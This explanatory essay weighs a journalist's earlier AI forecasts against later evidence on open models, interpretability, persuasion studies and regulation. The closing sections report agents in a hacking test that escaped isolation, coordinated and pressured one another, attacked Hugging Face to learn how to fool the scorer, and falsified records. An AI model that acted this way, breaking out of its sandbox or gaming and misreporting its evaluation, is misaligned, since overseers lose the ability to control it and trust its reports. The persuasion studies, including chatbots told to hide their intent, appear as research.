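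The forecast was wrong about performance, at least for the largest models. In July, Lambert ranked laboratories by their best model, putting Anthropic first, OpenAI second with a successor to GPT-5, Moonshot third and Alibaba eighth. Alibaba did better with small models. In August, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop, scored within a point of Chinese models dozens of times its size on Artificial Analysis' index, and Willison called it "truly astonishing". Developers downloaded and adapted Qwen more than any other model, but Kimi was the Chinese model that changed the argument in 2026.

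### What the United States should do about open models

Lambert has campaigned for something close to the proposal in the first headline. Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* announced the ATOM Project, originally called the American DeepSeek Project, his effort to increase investment in American open models. Yet he dislikes the simple story of a race. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he complained that "China will assuredly catch us in AI" gets attention because it is simple, and argued that the long-term outcome depends more on economics than on ability.

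Others make the case in terms of influence. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, argue that open tools will become the foundation for the work of startups and researchers around the world. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in such startups. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that America's strategy of focusing on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper alternative. Some evidence suggests that American companies can win users when they publish open models. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with a target for its size and found that large open models from OpenAI and Nvidia reached 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek's V3.2 fell well short.

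Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, objects that open-weight models slow AI down. They force the leading companies to charge less, which leaves less profit to spend on the next model and makes investors more cautious. Lambert agrees about the effect but welcomes it, because it gives society more time and leaves less power with a few companies. On this view, an American program of open models intended to win the race might slow it down.

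The more serious objection is safety, since nobody can take back published weights. In September 2026 Anthropic tested whether models could exploit software flaws to take control of a running program. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, succeeded in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The earlier GLM-5.2 never succeeded. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the finding fits Lambert's expectation that other models will gain each dangerous ability within months of the leaders.

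Unlike those who want restrictions, Lambert thinks a ban would only delay the spread of these abilities, and that meanwhile attackers could use Chinese models to probe American systems while the defenders had only restricted ones. He prefers that the best closed models stay several months ahead of open ones, so that people can fix weaknesses before an open model can exploit them. His plan depends on that gap, which he now estimates is smaller than he once thought. It also requires the United States to stay ahead of China, although he criticizes the race story.

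### Chinese rules and the Beijing AI Principles

Chinese researchers were warning against an AI race years before Knight did. The Beijing AI Principles, which he covered at MIT Technology Review in 2019, call for global cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". They also encourage research into the risks of AGI and superintelligence.

Critics objected that "Beijing" was misleading here because English speakers often use it to mean China's government. The principles came from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, working with universities, research institutes and an industry group that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The critics were right about who wrote the principles, which were not binding on anyone. But the academy had the support of the science ministry and the city government, and a committee of experts under the ministry published similar national principles a few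 weeks later. So the document was reasonable evidence of what Chinese officials would tolerate, though not of what they would do.

Since August 2023, the Chinese government has required companies that offer generative AI to the public in China to keep its output consistent with "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also complete a security assessment and register the algorithm with the authorities. When Trump revoked Biden's AI order in 2025, David Sacks complained that the order had burdened American companies without anyone asking whether China would do the same. China already had stricter rules for chatbots, although it wrote them largely to control what people can read. The rules do not apply to someone abroad who downloads Qwen or Kimi.

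In 2026, Chinese leaders expressed both enthusiasm for open models and concern about control. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a conference in Shanghai in July. Lambert inferred that the government saw no serious danger in current models, since it would otherwise have acted. That is plausible, but officials may also have seen the danger and cared more about winning users. In November, Xi urged the United States and China to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). At the same meeting, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI.

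### Talks between the two governments

The two governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety. Former officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that such talks would give Washington useful insight into China's progress and weaknesses. By that reasoning, even a government that sees AI as a race has a selfish reason to attend. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed on further talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

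Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the American side, had earlier written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. By November he expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release while still competing for supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

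On November 20 Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes beyond Xi's 2024 statement with Joe Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons, and it bears directly on the systems Knight wrote about. But "involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike or only that a person activated the system. It would also be hard for either country to check the other's software.

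The talks count against the bleakest reading of Knight's prophecy, since the two governments are still talking even though both want to win. A little evidence also supports the prophecy. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published a plan that began by declaring a race for "global dominance". Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at one of the meetings there said this made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. That is one person's remark, but it describes the effect Knight feared.

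The incident channel will be an early test of whether the two countries can cooperate while competing, because a country that reports a dangerous failure in one of its models also reveals what the model can do. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

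## How capable and how dangerous AI is: his doubts and the evidence since

Knight asked whether anyone could explain an AI failure long before the two governments discussed reporting such failures to each other. In *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI*, Knight (2017) described an experimental car that the chipmaker Nvidia had put on quiet roads in Monmouth County, New Jersey. The car had learned to drive from a person's example, not from a programmer's instructions, and a large neural network turned its sensor readings directly into steering and braking. If it had hit a tree or stopped at a green light, Nvidia's engineers might have been unable to say why.

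### The black box argument

Such a system is a black box, meaning that people can see what it does but not why. Knight argued that deep learning would not, or should not, transform medicine, finance and other industries until its creators understood it better and its users could hold it to account. Without that understanding, he wrote, it would be hard to predict when the inevitable failures would happen.

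The design agency Big Medium picked out the essay's medical example, a program called Deep Patient that looked for patterns in hundreds of thousands of medical records. It was surprisingly good at predicting schizophrenia, which is very difficult for doctors to predict. Joel Dudley, who led the project, did not know how it did this. Without a reason for such a prediction, a doctor can't easily check it or use it to justify changing a patient's drugs.

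Knight acknowledged that people are opaque too, but argued that we have ways of judging whom to trust, which may not work on a machine that decides differently from us. Scholars at the Institute for Advanced Study took up the comparison when they discussed his essay, according to the notes in YHouse's *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI*. One asked whether a machine's explanations were any worse than a person's, and another observed that people often choose by intuition and find their reasons afterwards. A third said that drivers do not need to know how a car runs, although a court might after a malfunction. That exception is a large one, because hospitals and armies also have to account for their failures. A model's mistake can also affect far more people than a doctor's, because every copy of the model can repeat it.

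Knight's argument failed as a prediction. Companies sold deep learning to the public without waiting for explanations, and even in 2024 nobody knew exactly how or why it worked, according to MIT Technology Review (2024). Whether they should have waited is harder to judge, because waiting would have kept useful tools from people for years.

Researchers have methods that partly explain a program's decisions. One highlights the parts of an input that most influenced a decision. If it highlights a stray mark instead of the tumor when a program diagnoses skin cancer, the program's makers know the program has learned the wrong thing. But researchers quoted in MIT CSAIL's *Explained* warn that it is often impossible to tell whether such an explanation is correct, and that explanations make even experts overconfident in a program's advice.

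By 2026 researchers could also read the reasoning that many language models write out before they act. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used about 1,300 records of such reasoning to work out why OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July. (An agent is a model that takes actions on a computer as well as answering questions.) But written reasoning can omit or misstate what drove a decision, and no method yet fully explains how a large model reaches an answer.

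### Scaling and human-level AI

In his 2023 interview with the Carnegie Council, Knight doubted that more data and compute alone would take AI to human level, though he would not bet on it. He thought next-word prediction missed much of human intelligence. In his view, that is the only kind of intelligence anyone can copy, and cognitive science, linguistics and neuroscience still can't explain most of it. He thought people in the field were "extrapolating massively" from one surprising year. He noted that even OpenAI had suggested scaling might not improve performance much more.

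In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who wanted the United States to reach AGI first, added up the yearly gains in compute and in the efficiency of training methods and extrapolated from them. He argued that they would soon produce another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and that AGI by 2027 was therefore plausible.

The results of 2026 look more like Aschenbrenner's forecast than Knight's hunch. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. When it launched in March, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's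 Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson (2026) recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. Their definitions differ only in some plus and minus signs. The determinant is easy to compute, but the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid.

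Knight had expected that human-level ability would not "suddenly fall into everybody's laps", and later evidence has counted against that part of his view. His narrower claim about scaling alone is still hard to test because, besides scaling their models, the companies trained them to reason through many steps and had them use tools and work in teams.

The evidence better supports Knight's description of the models as "weird and quirky". The Hugging Face investigators had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's strong models, to search records too long for people to read. According to METR (2026), the AI testing organization where two of the three investigators work, one of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough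 time would have avoided most of the errors. A model that proves theorems can therefore still be too unreliable to do a research assistant's work.

### Existential risk and present harms

Knight said that AI ethics had changed radically in 2023, with people who talked about existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control) pushing aside those who had worked on bias and misinformation. Britain was about to hold an international summit largely on the long-term dangers. He worried that governments would neglect the problems for which they could hold companies to account. He said nobody could disprove the existential risk, and he didn't claim it was imaginary.

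Geoffrey Hinton had left Google that May to speak freely about the danger. He argues that digital systems have an advantage over people because copies of a model can share everything each one learns, and that gaining more control is useful for almost any goal a system might have. In the week of Knight's interview, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023). They warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI, and that cybercrime and social manipulation could then escalate rapidly. On this view, work on present harms overlaps with work on preventing extinction, since both involve stopping AI systems from deceiving people and breaking into computers.

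*Big bang, low bar* recounts how the editors of *Nature* urged people in 2023 to stop talking about an AI doomsday, a blunter version of Knight's complaint. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such talk distracts people from present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments with 10,800 Americans and Britons, they showed some participants five news headlines about AI catastrophes, others five about present harms or benefits, and a control group none. The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Participants remained more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe throughout, and the catastrophe headlines did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms.

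One result suggested distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophes rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for running many tests. Their larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

This is good evidence about the public, but Knight was mainly worried about governments. A survey respondent can be concerned about bias and extinction at the same time, whereas a two-day summit or a ministry with limited staff may have to choose between them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) also give a reason to doubt that talk of extinction ever influenced the public much. They argue that it has not produced lasting mobilization, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

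### How chatbots persuade

Knight thought people were paying too little attention to a more ordinary danger, that talking with a machine can shift someone's views. He imagined a voice assistant whose maker had designed it to recommend a product very convincingly. He added that governments could run misinformation campaigns so subtle that people wouldn't recognize them as campaigns.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this kind of influence on 76,977 British adults. Each talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The conversations raised agreement by an average of 9.4 points compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive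 combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who had initially disagreed by 26.5. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

Knight had said that companies could use human feedback to make a model convincing, and one of the training methods closely resembled this. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model chose among them. This raised the effect of a small open-weight Llama model from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. Making a model ten times larger added only about 1.6 points.

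Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence. Storytelling and moral appeals worked less well, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. But when told to supply facts, the most persuasive version of GPT-4o was also less accurate, with 62% of its claims correct, compared with 78% under other instructions. The participants were paid volunteers, and their conversations averaged nine minutes. It is unclear how many people would choose to argue about politics with a chatbot for that long.

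People shop without such encouragement, which makes a second experiment closer to Knight's example. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive, after secretly marking a fifth of the catalog as sponsored. The share who picked a sponsored book depended on how the researchers promoted it:

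| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide its intent | 40.7% |

The small difference between the first two rows was not statistically significant, so the chat format had little effect by itself. The instruction to persuade was what raised the rate. Only 22.3% of the people who talked with the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, and 14.6% did when it hid its intent. Hiding the intent reduced the chatbot's influence, but its rate was still nearly double the search engine's. Participants gave up at most a $1 bonus to keep the book, and people may be more careful when choosing a car or a mortgage. Even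 so, Knight's warning about selling has held up better than any other he gave in the interview.

### Regulation as theater

Much of the regulation Knight saw in 2023 felt to him like "theater", a way for officials to show they were doing something. A European rule on chatbots gives his complaint some support. Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI. The week before the rule took effect, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this kind of disclosure on 1,500 British adults, using 60 political issues on which earlier chatbots had been persuasive.

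The chatbot shifted people's opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 when they saw no notice and by 13.1 when they saw a prominent AI label, so the label made no meaningful difference. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to a machine. A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. Their opinions shifted by 6.3 points. A rule requiring companies to disclose what a chatbot is trying to do can therefore protect people. The "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment had much less effect, perhaps because they revealed so little about the chatbot's sales tactics.

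Knight expected even less from Washington. He said officials believed AI could strengthen the economy and the military, so "the last thing they want to do is pump the brakes". He compared AI with self-driving cars, which the government had been reluctant to regulate because it wanted the industry to take off. He also pointed to lobbying by very rich companies.

Days after the interview, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The order had some force, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. That spring the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) criticized the provision for coming from legislators who knew little about the technology, and the Senate later removed it. Knight's pessimism looked justified up to this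 point.

In June 2026, Trump issued an order calling for a voluntary arrangement under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release. The government had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the arrangement and its consequences.

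In September the administration went back to voluntary promises with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

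Knight was right about the appeal of voluntary rules, but he underestimated what officials could do with their existing powers. The action against Anthropic was hardly the meaningful regulation he had in mind, though. As of November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing arrangement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), so outsiders have little basis for judging whether the arrangement makes anyone safer.

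### Closed models and the July attack

Knight also complained about the companies' secrecy. He objected that some of them wanted a national register of permitted AI developers that would include only themselves, while they refused to reveal how their models worked. A company can let researchers study a powerful model without publishing it, which is closer to what Knight asked for and avoids the companies' best objection, that publishing a model also gives it to attackers. He had read papers in which models tried to deceive people, and wanted to know whether this was a real problem and how easy it was to fix. He found much of the talk about existential risk "performative" and thought the details of how models misbehave deserved more attention.

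The July attack on Hugging Face provided such details. OpenAI was running a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, with thousands of agents that should have been isolated from one another. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Some agents gave others assignments, and some recruited agents that had little left to gain and pressed them to risk failing their own tasks for the good of the group. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task.

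Knight had heard from people he respected that language models lacked goals of their own. These agents were pursuing a goal people had given them, to pass a test, but they devised the projects and decided how to divide the work themselves.

The investigators found that the agents' main aim in the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. At first the agents had seemed to want to steal the test's answers, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. They expected the scorer to check whether they had solved the task in the intended way, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this. Fixing the impossible tasks might have removed the motive to fool the scorer, which guarding the answers better would not have done.

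The evidence on Knight's question about deception is mixed. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But agents falsified parts of at least 7% of the records, in small trials of a technique meant to fool the scorer. The same technique could mislead a person reading the records.

Outsiders learned all this because OpenAI let them in, on terms it largely set. The three investigators had six days on its premises. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove information that was not already public, although they said they had noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the records, even though it had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had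 misled them.

METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from several companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions. After the attack, METR asked companies to give independent researchers enough access to run the models and search the training data, according to The Decoder. In the OpenAI investigation, investigators were not allowed to examine how training had produced the behavior.
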